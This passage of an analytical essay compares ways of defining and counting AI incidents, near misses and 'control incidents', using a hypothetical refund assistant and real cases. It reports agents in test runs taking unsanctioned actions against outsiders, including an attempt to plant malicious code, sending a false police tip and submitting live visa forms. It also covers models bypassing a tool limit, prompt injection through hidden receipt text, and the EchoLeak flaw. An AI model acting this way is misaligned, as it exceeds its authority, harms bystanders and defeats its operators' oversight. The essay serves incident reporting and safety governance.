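The later categories fit the shop less well. A £65 loss that nobody recovers is permanent but trivial, and it should not rank above a dispute that went to a tribunal. The index can combine permanence with seriousness because permanent injury to a patient is nearly always serious. Dixon and Frase's proposed form would suit the shop better because it records the severity of a harm separately from whether anyone can remedy it. Categories H and I also reveal a gap in the owner's list of unacceptable outcomes, which covers refunds, customer details and the shop's terms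 but not dangerous advice.

NCC MERP specifies in its index that an error of omission does reach the patient. By the same rule, the shop cannot class a wrongful refusal as a near miss just because no money moved.

If every record has a category, the shop can produce either side's figure from the same log. Seven of its eight entries belong in the index, all except entry 3, where the model correctly refused a late request. Categories C to I contain four events, which matches the outcome-based count after staff corrected entry 6. Categories E to I contain the two events that did harm, or three if leaking an address counts as harm in itself, as the OECD would probably hold. The broad definition loses no information as long as readers can see the categories along with the figure.

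### Totals quoted without their classes

That condition is easy to break, and even entries in the AI Incident Database sometimes break it. Paeth and colleagues use Uber's red lights as their example of near harm, an event that would have hurt someone if the surroundings had been different. But the database's summary of *Incident 8* alleges that Uber's system "harmed Pedestrians and Motorists", so someone who saw only the entry would count it as harm. The entry also dates the event to August 2014, more than two years before the first press reports, so anyone plotting incidents by year would misplace it.

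The distinction can disappear within a single publication. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) correctly describes the database as holding more than 1,200 "incidents of harm or near misses". But one sentence earlier it describes the database as tracking "realized harm", and its summary says the number of "AI harm incidents" has surged. CSET's shorter *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* repeats the claim about the surge, as does a trade-press article, *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks* (Mitchell, 2025). Harm may well have surged as fast as the total, but the total alone cannot show this because it includes near misses. Readers of the article would have no reason to suspect that near misses are counted.

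*Reports* and *incidents* are also easy to confuse. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) says the AI Incident Database has "more than 2,000 reports of AI harms". In the database, a report is a source document such as a news article, and several reports can describe one event. When McGregor and colleagues gave a similar figure in 2022, the 2,000 reports covered only a little over 300 incidents, some of them near harms. A reader who mistakes reports for incidents could therefore overestimate the number of harms by a factor of more than six. The 2024 paper also claims that such databases do not track near misses, which contradicts the AI Incident Database's own definition.

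Treating every incident as a harm can also change how industries compare. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* compare all the entries that CSET has classified with those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. Information and communication comes first in both lists, with 82 entries in the first and 59 in the second. Arts and entertainment is second among all entries, with 35 to transport's 28, but transport is ahead by 21 to 19 among those that meet the definition. Education drops from 15 to 6. Near misses do not explain the whole difference, because an entry can also fail the definition for other reasons, for example if nobody can link the harm directly to an AI system. CSET also did not choose the entries at random, so the figures should not be applied to the rest of the database. They do show that the size of the error varies by industry, so no single correction to the total would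 fix it.

Authors who want to quote only the harms often can't, because most entries in the database have no CSET classification. CSET had applied its framework to just over 200 entries when the database held more than 1,200. The shop has far fewer events and can classify all of them. It can report seven events, four of which reached someone and two of which cost someone money, instead of announcing seven incidents.

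## The case for treating a crossed boundary as the incident

An assistant that can take actions may break a rule without harming anyone. The headphone shop's assistant did this when it paid two eligible customers without the required human approval. Those payments are incidents only under the boundary-based definition. The argument for counting them is that they show the shop's approval rule does not reliably prevent unapproved payments.

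A crossed boundary that causes no harm may be more useful to know about than a near miss. When a reviewer catches a bad refund, the shop learns that its last barrier worked. If the assistant instead pays a refund without approval, it has bypassed that barrier, and the payment is harmless only because the customer happened to be owed the money.

Suppose the shop pays 200 refunds above £100 each month, the assistant skips approval for one in every 100, and one in 20 of the refunds it tries to pay is ineligible. The shop would have about two breaches a month but only one wrong payment from them every ten months or so, which gives the owner time to fix the fault before it costs anything. This assumes the assistant skips approval for good and bad refunds equally often. If it mostly skips approval for refunds a reviewer would have refused, the first breach may also cost the shop money.

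An operator should also be able to detect a breach sooner than its effects. A payment with no approval beside it appears in the shop's own records the same day, whereas a person who loses money may take months to complain. But early detection depends on somebody checking the records. During a test in July 2026, a model made by the AI company Anthropic sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the tip went undetected for 72 days.

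### What the US agencies mean by a "control incident"

The clearest official version of this view is the guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 16 October 2026. According to National Law Review, the limits an agent breaks in a control incident can be "explicit or implicit", but the operator must have imposed them to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight.

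The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outsiders, exploiting a weakness that someone left by mistake, and making unauthorised payments. The shop's two refunds fit the last example if they are "significant".

A control near-miss is an event that risks becoming a control incident but does not become one. In the shop, this might happen if the assistant tried to make a payment without approval and the payment system refused it. The £180 refund that the permission check rejected would not qualify, because the assistant, though wrong about the policy, sent the instruction to the check as it was supposed to and never exceeded its authority. A shop's register of near misses and its register of control near-misses could therefore share few entries.

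"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. This excludes *prompt injection*, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material the model will read. Suppose a customer attaches a receipt with hidden text telling the assistant to pay £180 without approval, and the assistant pays. The agencies would treat the payment as instructed, even though a fraudster gave the instruction. They also treat an action as instructed if it results from a *backdoor*, where someone has tampered with the model in advance to make it misbehave.

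The exclusion exists because the two kinds of failure need different repairs. After a prompt injection, the shop should look for the fraudster and restrict what a customer's attachment can trigger. If nobody told the assistant to skip approval, the fault lies in the model, its instructions or its permissions, and other businesses that use the same model may have it too. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) makes a similar point about jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model out of its rules. A jailbreak and an unprompted breach may produce the same headline, but only the jailbreak involves someone trying to make the system misbehave.

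An uninstructed action can be accidental. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an Anthropic test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times by mistake because it assumed another confirmation page would follow. It probably misunderstood how the website worked, but it still did what its operator had told it not to do.

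The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying that the guidance, which mainly concerns training and evaluation, is aimed particularly at "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" and other high-risk systems closed to the public. A refund assistant is very different from those systems, so a shop that adopts the definition is using one written for a setting where a breach can be much more dangerous.

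### The older cybersecurity definition

US cybersecurity teams have long classed some harmless events as incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from a 2014 federal law. Under that definition, an event is an incident if, without lawful authority, it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. An event is also an incident if it violates a law, security policy, security procedure or acceptable-use policy, or poses an imminent threat of doing so.

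The definition does not require damage. One example given for it is an attacker who obtains administrator credentials at a software provider, which puts customers' data at risk even if the attacker never copies any. The definition is partly boundary-based, because breaking a policy is enough, but it is also broad enough to include an imminent breach.

The October guidance classes that imminent breach as a near-miss. If staff lock a thief out just before he gets into the shop's payment system, that counts as an incident under the cybersecurity definition. But if the assistant is about to pay without approval and the payment system blocks it, that is a near-miss under the October guidance. A manager who adds up the "incidents" in both logs would count the first close call but not the second.

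The two definitions also differ in the AI system's role. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a system or its information, and Nelson (2026) notes in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that an AI system can be a target like any other. In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into someone else's computer.

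The shop's unapproved refunds are hard to classify under the older definition because nobody broke in; the assistant has a valid login for the payment system. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* observes that an account can have permission to use a tool even when the task does not authorise every use of it, and gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but not place an order. The refunds break a "security procedure" only if the shop regards human approval as a security measure rather than as bookkeeping. The newer definition avoids that question because it covers any limit the operator imposed to ensure human oversight.

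### The UK test runs of July 2026

The following two cases, the UK test runs and the US visa applications, arose in testing, not in deployment. They are useful for comparing definitions but not for estimating how often assistants in public use exceed their limits.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. The agents were meant to work on a simulated network, but AISI had given them access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters to measure what the models could do without them. In 10 of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

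AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, and the project's maintainer refused it. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, though Business Standard reports that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances.

Under the outcome-based definition, the classification depends on what AISI had ruled out. If the unacceptable outcome was malicious code in a real project, this was a near miss, because the maintainer's review stopped the code. But an agent also sent messages and files, some of them harmful, to real people. If AISI had ruled out any contact with outsiders, the case was an incident because the messages arrived, even if every recipient ignored them.

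Under the broad definition, the case is an incident either way, because the code could easily have harmed people who installed the software. Eurasia Review calls it both "the British incident" and a near miss, which makes sense only if near misses are a kind of incident.

This is also an incident under the boundary-based definition, but only because that definition includes implicit limits. The agents went beyond the scope of the exercise, which plainly did not include attacking strangers. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), they used internet access that AISI had given them, nothing escaped AISI's sandbox (the enclosed environment in which they ran), and they never tried to get out.

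Counting implicit limits is sensible because no operator can list everything an agent must not do. But it lets operators decide after an event what the limits were, which the shop tried to prevent by listing its unacceptable outcomes before launch. A general rule written in advance would solve most of the problem. For instance, the shop could say that the assistant may contact only the customer it is talking to and change only that customer's orders.

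AISI's own response followed the reasoning behind the boundary-based definition, since it acted without evidence that anyone had been hurt. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and it declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovery. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, AISI reported that it could resume most of the paused tests after tightening controls on internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs its tests. The attacks on real software also prompted Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) to run a fully simulated test, reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. A newer model attempted such attacks at a higher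 rate than two earlier ones, though it may have behaved differently because it could tell that the setting was simulated.

The number of incidents is less clear, and could be one, 10 or 19. AISI declared one incident and, according to The Hacker News, warned that the 19 actions were not 19 independent breaches, because most came from a few related chains of behaviour driven largely by one agent. The US definition allows them to be counted as a single incident, since it describes an occurrence in which "one or more" agents take several actions. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI did not present this as a comparison, and nothing shows that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

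AISI's figure of 10 in 122, or about 8%, is not a failure rate for AI products either. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. AISI's proportion is nearly 2,000 times higher, probably because the two organisations ran different tests under different conditions and may have counted different things.

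### The visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on outside websites during testing. The US State Department said one of the company's models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's live website. Hoefer reports that all 20 were incomplete, that the department processed none, and that it said its systems were never compromised. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025.

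Anthropic says an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. PJ Media notes that Anthropic did not say which agency received it. Hoefer treats this case as the source of the visa applications, which seems likely.

Someone who counts outcomes would again need to know what Anthropic had ruled out. If it had ruled out submitting anything to a live government website, the outcome occurred 20 times. If it had ruled out an official's decision on a false application, the outcome never occurred. Even then, the case would be a near miss only if a barrier had prevented the outcome, such as department software that rejects incomplete forms. It would not be a near miss if the applications sat in a queue that nobody read, because the outcome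 would have been prevented by luck.

The broad definition may not cover the case. It includes events that came close to causing harm, and it is hard to see what harm an incomplete visa application could have done beyond wasting an official's time. Supporters of the boundary-based definition argue more simply that the model was supposed to stay in a practice environment and did not. Whatever was meant to keep it there would presumably have failed just as easily if the real form had taken effect immediately. Hoefer, writing after the agencies published their definition, says the case looks a lot like a control incident.

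A crossed boundary would still have to be "significant", and Anthropic and the White House disagreed about that. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic said the cases it disclosed had "minimal real-world impact". The White House described the same cases as "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Anthropic's phrase describes the results of the model's actions, while the White House's describes the actions themselves. The agencies' definition applies "significant" to the actions, so a small impact does not settle the question.

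### When a trivial breach counts as much as a grave one

An unapproved refund of £101 and a 34-hour attempt to plant malicious code would each count as one crossed boundary. The count also depends on how many limits the operator sets. A cautious shop that requires approval for refunds, discounts and address changes gives its assistant three rules to break, while a careless shop that requires no approvals will have no breaches to count. A broad count has much the same problem when filters improve. Counting breaches of implicit limits helps a little, because the careless shop cannot avoid every incident by writing nothing down, but it will still have fewer than the cautious one.

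The agencies address this with the word "significant", which lets an operator leave out breaches that don't matter. But the definition sets no threshold, and the importance of a breach is not always obvious. Search Engine Journal reports that several Claude models got round a length limit on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic had set the limit to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks, so getting round it was more than a technicality. What the limit protects is a better test of significance than how large the breach looks.

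The guidance also recommends severity scoring, which lets an operator record a minor breach without treating it as an emergency. Anthropic did something similar when it reviewed its test transcripts. According to the company's report, as quoted by PJ Media, Anthropic first looked for cases as severe as the cyber incidents it had disclosed that summer. It found none, then widened the search to less severe cases. The visa applications and the police tip came to light in that period.

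The shop could score each breach on what the limit protects, whether any other barrier remained, and the outcome. The two unapproved refunds would score low on outcome, since the customers were owed the money, and moderate on the limit, which protects the shop from losing a few hundred pounds at a time. No other barrier remained, so somebody should find the fault that week. If the assistant had sent the whole customer list to a supplier, that breach would score high on all three. Scoring answers the objection as long as the shop reports the scores with the count, but it also brings outcomes back into a definition meant to exclude them.

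### What matters to the people affected

If a fraudster's hidden instructions lead the assistant to pay out £5,000 in a month, the shop loses the money but has no control incidents under the agencies' definition. This is the more serious objection for a business that serves the public. An executive at the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the guidance looks at events from the laboratory's side. He says that four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, and that about half reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He writes that the event is an intrusion for them, whatever the laboratory calls it.

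His company sells security services, and he does not show the tally behind his estimate of more than 80 cases. But his point about victims does not depend on that estimate. A customer whose address has leaked has the same problem whether the assistant leaked it unprompted or because of a hidden instruction.

Four events at the shop show how much the choice of definition matters.

| Event | Outcome-based | Broad | US agencies' definition |
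|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays an eligible £150 refund without approval | Not counted | Not counted | Incident, if significant |
| Hidden text in a receipt makes the assistant pay an ineligible refund | Incident | Incident | Not a control incident |
| The assistant tells a customer that she can return opened earphones, and she loses money by relying on it | Incident | Incident | Not a control incident |
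| The assistant sends the customer list to a supplier without being told to | Incident | Incident | Incident |

One reply is that the shop can put the hidden text under another heading, since the agencies present a control incident as an addition to the existing cybersecurity definition, which already covers attacks. A boundary-based definition also doesn't have to exclude prompt injection. Someone using it could count the fraudulent refund as an incident, because the assistant paid without the required approval, and record the cause in a separate column. The agencies' version excludes prompt injection because it is meant to help developers find out when a model has gone beyond its instructions without an attacker's help.

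Defining an incident as a crossed boundary leaves out the false answer about earphones. The shop built the assistant to answer questions, so it did not exceed its authority by answering one badly. The same is true of the Air Canada chatbot, whose answer cost a customer several hundred dollars. False answers are the most familiar way for a public assistant to fail, so a business cannot rely on this definition alone. NIST seems to recognise the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says that NIST is considering a separate part of its main guidance for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

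Victims also sometimes care about more than effects. A spam filter caught the false murder tip before any investigator in Philadelphia saw it. The police department agreed that its safeguards had limited the impact, but said this did not diminish "the seriousness of an AI system presenting fabricated information". The department had suffered almost no effect, but it still wanted to know what the system had done and objected to the two-month delay in finding and reporting the tip.

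### Deciding whether anyone gave the instruction

Excluding prompt injection also creates a practical difficulty, because staff may not know what caused a breach when they discover it. The BeyondTrust article that Lebanon24 summarises argues that the agent's intent is usually unknown at that point. Investigators do have the account the agent used, its permissions and a record of its actions.

The definition depends on whether anyone directed the action, not on intent. Direction is easier to investigate than intent, but it still takes work. To show that nobody directed the payment, the shop would have to check everything the assistant read before making it, including the customer's message, her attachments and any web pages it opened. The assistant's own explanation is weak evidence. Eurasia Review warns that an agent's fluent account cannot replace tool logs, network records and the accounts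 of the people affected.

The shop can record the crossed limit at once and leave the cause open. Staff log a £150 payment without approval as a breach on the day they find it, with the cause marked "unknown". If they later discover hidden text in a receipt, they move the event to the cybersecurity log and keep the original entry with its date. While the cause is unknown, they should stop the assistant from making payments on its own, since the approval rule has failed whoever was responsible.

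## Where the line falls in hard cases

Sensible staff could disagree about some log entries even after choosing a definition. The table lists seven such events at the headphone shop. The outcome-based column uses the owner's list of unacceptable outcomes, which includes false statements about the shop's terms. The broad column follows Dixon and Frase, who accept either chance or a barrier as the reason no harm occurred.

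| Event | Outcome-based | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| A customer reads a false answer and does not believe it | Incident without harm | Incident |
| The bank's fraud team holds back an ineligible refund | Near miss | Incident |
| Both of the shop's barriers allow an ineligible refund, but the bank's systems are down and the request expires | Neither | Incident |
| The permission check stops an ineligible refund that the assistant has already promised | One incident and one near miss | Two incidents |
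| A customer relies on a false answer and loses money 14 months later | Incident from the day he read it | Incident |
| An ineligible refund reaches a customer, who pays it back | Incident | Incident |
| The assistant drafts the same false answer in 3,000 chats, and a filter stops 2,990 | 10 incidents and 2,990 near misses | 3,000 incidents |

None of the seven cases is a control incident under the US agencies' boundary-based definition, because the assistant makes each mistake while doing work the shop gave it. A case would become one only if the assistant also broke a limit, for example by paying without the required approval.

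### Errors that someone else notices

A false answer counts as an incident even if the customer does not believe it, because it still reached her. The customers who write back to say that an answer is wrong are the ones who did not believe it, so a shop that left out their cases would discard the false answers it has the best evidence for.

It is harder to decide whether an outsider counts as a barrier. The maintainer who refused the malicious code in the UK test runs was a barrier, because maintainers review code to keep bad code out. A customer who spots an error is not, because she asks the shop a question when she doesn't know the answer. The bank's fraud team is like the maintainer because its job is to screen payments. It acts before the money reaches the customer's account, so the event is a near miss. The log should name the bank as the barrier, though, because both of the shop's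 own barriers failed.

An outsider can also act too late to prevent an incident. If the assistant emails the customer list to a supplier, the shop has an incident even if a clerk there deletes it unread, because the details leaked as soon as the clerk could open the file.

### Luck and barriers

Staff can usually tell a barrier from luck by asking whether whatever stopped the failure would stop it again next week, as the permission check would and a bank outage would not. A reviewer who opens an order only because she recognises the customer's name falls between the two. The shop put her there to stop bad refunds and she stopped one, so the event is a near miss. But staff should record in the log why she looked, because she might well have approved the same request from a stranger.

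Dixon and Frase's broad definition has an advantage here because it covers the bank outage automatically. A team that counts outcomes can get the same benefit by adding a category for events that only chance stopped, provided people remember to use it.

### Mixed, delayed and reversed outcomes

When the permission check stops a refund that the assistant has already promised, the event needs two linked log entries, one for the blocked refund and one for the false promise. With only one entry, the log would omit either the false promise or the fact that the check worked. Under the boundary-based test, the promise would also count as a crossed limit if the owner had told the assistant never to promise a refund before the check had run.

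When harm is delayed, two definitions can agree that there was one incident but put it in different years. Suppose the assistant tells a customer in March that his new headphones have a two-year guarantee, when they have only one year. They fail 14 months later and he pays £60 for a repair. Someone who counts outcomes would date the incident to March, when the customer read the false statement. Under the OECD's definition, there was only a hazard until May of the following year.

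Some harms have no clear date. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which families were falsely accused of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It is just as hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor also has to choose between one entry for the whole scandal and one for each family.

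Staff may find out even later. The security executive writing in TechRadar says OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach by one of its agents, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. The shop should therefore record when the outcome occurred, when any harm followed and when staff found out, and say which of these dates its monthly figures use.

A reversed payment is easier to classify if the shop has already decided when a payment counts as having arrived. Suppose a refund takes three days to reach a customer's account. If a nightly check finds an ineligible refund on the second day and recalls it, the check has acted as a barrier and the event is a near miss. If the customer returns the money on the fifth day, the shop has had an incident and then repaired it. If the assistant paid without approval, neither recall nor repayment changes the boundary-based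 verdict, because the breach was complete when it sent the payment.

### One fault in thousands of chats

In the table's last row, one wrong sentence in a policy document counts as ten incidents or 3,000, depending on the definition. Editors at the AI Incident Database might record a single incident and treat the repeats as variants. Each figure is accurate but misleading on its own. A reader who sees "3,000 incidents" will expect thousands of injured customers, while one who sees "1" may not realise that the assistant kept making the same mistake for weeks. The shop can avoid both misreadings by reporting how many faults there were, how many false answers the assistant drafted and how many of those customers read.

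Paeth and colleagues point out that even a small chance of a made-up answer can affect thousands of people when a system has millions of users. If 400 shops rent the same assistant from one supplier, each may see two or three false answers and think little of it. Only the supplier could see that the total was about a thousand. Sidhu and colleagues list harm spread over many deployments among the unsettled questions.

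Repetition can also produce a harm that no single chat contains. Suppose the assistant offers slightly smaller goodwill vouchers to customers who write in poor English. Each voucher is within the rules and pleases the customer who gets it. The unfairness shows only when somebody compares thousands of chats, so staff who sort events one at a time would miss it whichever of the three definitions they used. The owner would have to list unequal treatment as an unacceptable outcome and check for it separately.

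Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, similarly criticise the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents. They argue that it assumes one system failing on one occasion, and so misses harm that builds up from many events or from several systems reacting to one another. In one of their examples, attackers split a cyberattack into tasks that each looked innocent to Claude. The criticism seems fair, because although the draft covers indirect causes, such as a doctor relying on a misread scan, that case still involves a single error leading to a single injury.

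### When a refusal becomes a near miss

Suppose three fraudsters each send the shop a receipt with hidden text telling the assistant to pay them £90. A filter removes the first text before the model reads it. The model reads the second text but ignores it. The model obeys the third text and drafts the refund, which the permission check rejects. No money moves in any of the three cases, and a log that records only the final result would show three refused payments.

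Only the third is a near miss. In the other two, the shop's defences worked as the owner expected at the first opportunity, so these are blocked attempts. In the third, the model failed and something else had to make up for it. A workable rule is that a refusal becomes a near miss when part of the system has already gone wrong and a later barrier stops the result. The hospital examples fit this rule because staff had already connected the blood to the wrong patient's line when they noticed.

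Whether a rejected refund counts as a near miss depends on what the owner expects each part of the system to get right. If the shop wants the model to judge whether customers qualify, a draft refund for an ineligible customer is an error, and the check's rejection of it is a near miss. If the owner designed the assistant to pass every refund request to the check and let the software decide, both the draft and the rejection are normal. Two shops with identical logs could therefore correctly report very different numbers of near misses, so each should write down which decisions it assigns to the model and which to the check.

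Staff also need to see what happened before the refusal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and the businesses using their agents keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request. Its framework is meant for explaining incidents but, according to the paper, can also identify what contributed to a hazard. The shop's log would show whether the model had obeyed or ignored the hidden text.

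An error can be a near miss even if it still had three barriers ahead of it. A stricter rule would count only events that reached the last barrier. That would keep the register short and match the ordinary meaning of "near", but it would make the shop classify the same fault differently depending on the size of the refund. A £65 refund faces only the permission check, while a £180 refund faces the check and then the reviewer. If the model wrongly drafts both and the check rejects both, only the £65 refund would count as a near miss under the stricter rule, and the £180 refund would be a routine event. The shop could also stop such errors from counting as near misses by adding another barrier at the end, even if that barrier caught nothing.

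The US agencies also do not require an error to have reached the last barrier to count as a control near-miss. According to National Law Review, a "reasonably foreseeable" risk is enough, and such a risk could be several steps from happening. It seems better to use the term for any error that a barrier caught, and to record separately how many barriers remained.

### EchoLeak, a hazard with no known victim

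A flaw can be serious before it harms anyone. In January 2025 researchers at the start-up Aim Security found one, which Aim called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that an outsider could have used an email to obtain a user's private information without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered further problems in May, and had repaired the flaw by the time Aim published its findings in June. Microsoft said its customers were unaffected. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, includes a CISA assessment from 14 June 2025 that lists exploitation as "none".

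On that evidence, EchoLeak was a hazard. As far as anyone knows, no attack on a customer had begun, so there was nothing for a barrier to stop, and the severity of the possible consequences doesn't make it a near miss. The OECD would also class it as a hazard, and the AI Incident Database's editors would probably call it an issue. Even a successful attack would have been an ordinary cybersecurity incident, because the US agencies exclude prompt injection from control incidents.

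Ezell and colleagues describe testers using the EchoLeak flaw to extract sensitive information. If the testers used accounts set up for the purpose, their test does not make EchoLeak an incident, but it does make the flaw a much more worrying hazard than a theoretical weakness, because they showed that the existing barriers would fail.

The lack of a known victim also doesn't prove that there was no victim. The testers could take information without the user's knowledge, so a real victim might have had no reason to complain. If someone later found in an old log that a customer's files had leaked in March 2025, Microsoft would have an incident dated March. The length of the exposure matters for the same reason. Aim's co-founder told Goldman that five months was a very long time for a repair of this kind, but a hazard register that records only the date of discovery would not show how long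 the exposure lasted.

### Twenty doctors and four flawed drafts

The shop relies on a person to catch what its software misses. Many hospitals likewise have a doctor read AI-drafted replies to patients before they go out. Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement in a 2025 simulation. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 practising primary-care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained significant errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

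At least 65% of the doctors missed each of the four errors, and 35% to 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* adds that the doctors came from 13 clinical sites and, on average, missed the errors in two thirds of the flawed drafts.

No patient received any of these messages. If the doctors had been writing to real patients, each flawed draft would have had one of three results.

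| What the doctor did | Doctors per flawed draft | Outcome-based | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the error | At most 7 of 20 | Near miss | Incident |
| Changed something else and left the error in | At least 4 of 20 | Incident | Incident |
| Sent the draft unchanged | 7 to 9 of 20 | Incident | Incident |

Across the four drafts, at least 52 of 80 messages would have reached a patient with the error still in them. Whether harm followed would have depended on the patient and on people later in the process, such as a pharmacist who noticed the misspelt name. Under the boundary-based definition, none of the 80 would count, because the AI tool's job was to write drafts and it did nothing beyond that.

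The doctors in the middle row edited the message, but the error still got through. Anyone who keeps a log would therefore be mistaken to treat an edited reply as a checked one.

The researchers suggest that the doctors became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The study is small and artificial, and doctors may behave differently with patients they know. Other evidence is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described treatment that nobody had given, and all but the least experienced of six doctors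 removed the false statement.

These results are too different in method to average, but they suggest that a reviewer's catch rate depends heavily on the kind of error. *For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. That could explain the blood clot and the sick child, but not the misspelt medicine, which was on the screen.

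Human review is still a barrier if the reviewer sees the draft before it goes out and can stop it. Someone who reads yesterday's chats is auditing, and can only discover incidents that have already happened. But a single remaining barrier may give very little protection. If the shop's reviewer did no better than the doctors, she would approve two out of every three bad refunds she reviewed.

### Whether trained people agree

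All these rules need someone to apply them, and two people may apply them differently. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree. Researchers often prefer *kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Suppose two employees each sort the same 100 log entries, and each labels 90 as near misses and 10 as incidents. By chance alone, they would agree on about 82 entries (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they agree on 88, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Even with 88% agreement, only four of the ten entries that each employee labeled as incidents are the same.

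Real reviewers show the same gap between percentage agreement and kappa. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers judged whether 50 harmful drug reactions were avoidable. Pairs of reviewers agreed in 52% to 90% of cases, but the overall kappa was only 0.31. Reviewers did better in the Dutch study *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice*, where they agreed 82% to 86% of the time on whether a patient's file contained a preventable adverse event, with a kappa of 0.58.

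These studies assess whether harm was preventable or how severe it was, which is not quite the same as whether an event was a near miss or an incident. *Getting the whole story*, which compares patients' complaints with staff reports, reached a kappa of 0.63 for the level of harm. But its coders entered near misses as "no harm", so the figure doesn't show whether they could tell a near miss from an error that reached a patient without causing harm.

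In medical studies, reviewers seem to agree more when categories are fewer and broader. In *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients*, clinicians separated preventable from non-preventable events with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.55. When they had to separate "definitely" from "probably" preventable events, kappa fell to between 0.30 and 0.40. In *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery*, four trained reviewers reached only fair agreement across 18 categories of error, although they agreed well on a few, including technical errors and communication failures.

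A better form may improve agreement between reviewers less than one would hope. The emergency-department study compared three ways of judging preventability, and the choice made no significant difference to how well clinicians agreed with each other. The three methods gave almost the same answers, with kappas of 0.88 to 0.99 between them, so most of the disagreement came from the people rather than the form. This suggests that a team with a reasonable definition of "incident" will gain little by refining its wording. The three definitions of "incident" are still not interchangeable, because each requires reviewers to answer a different question.

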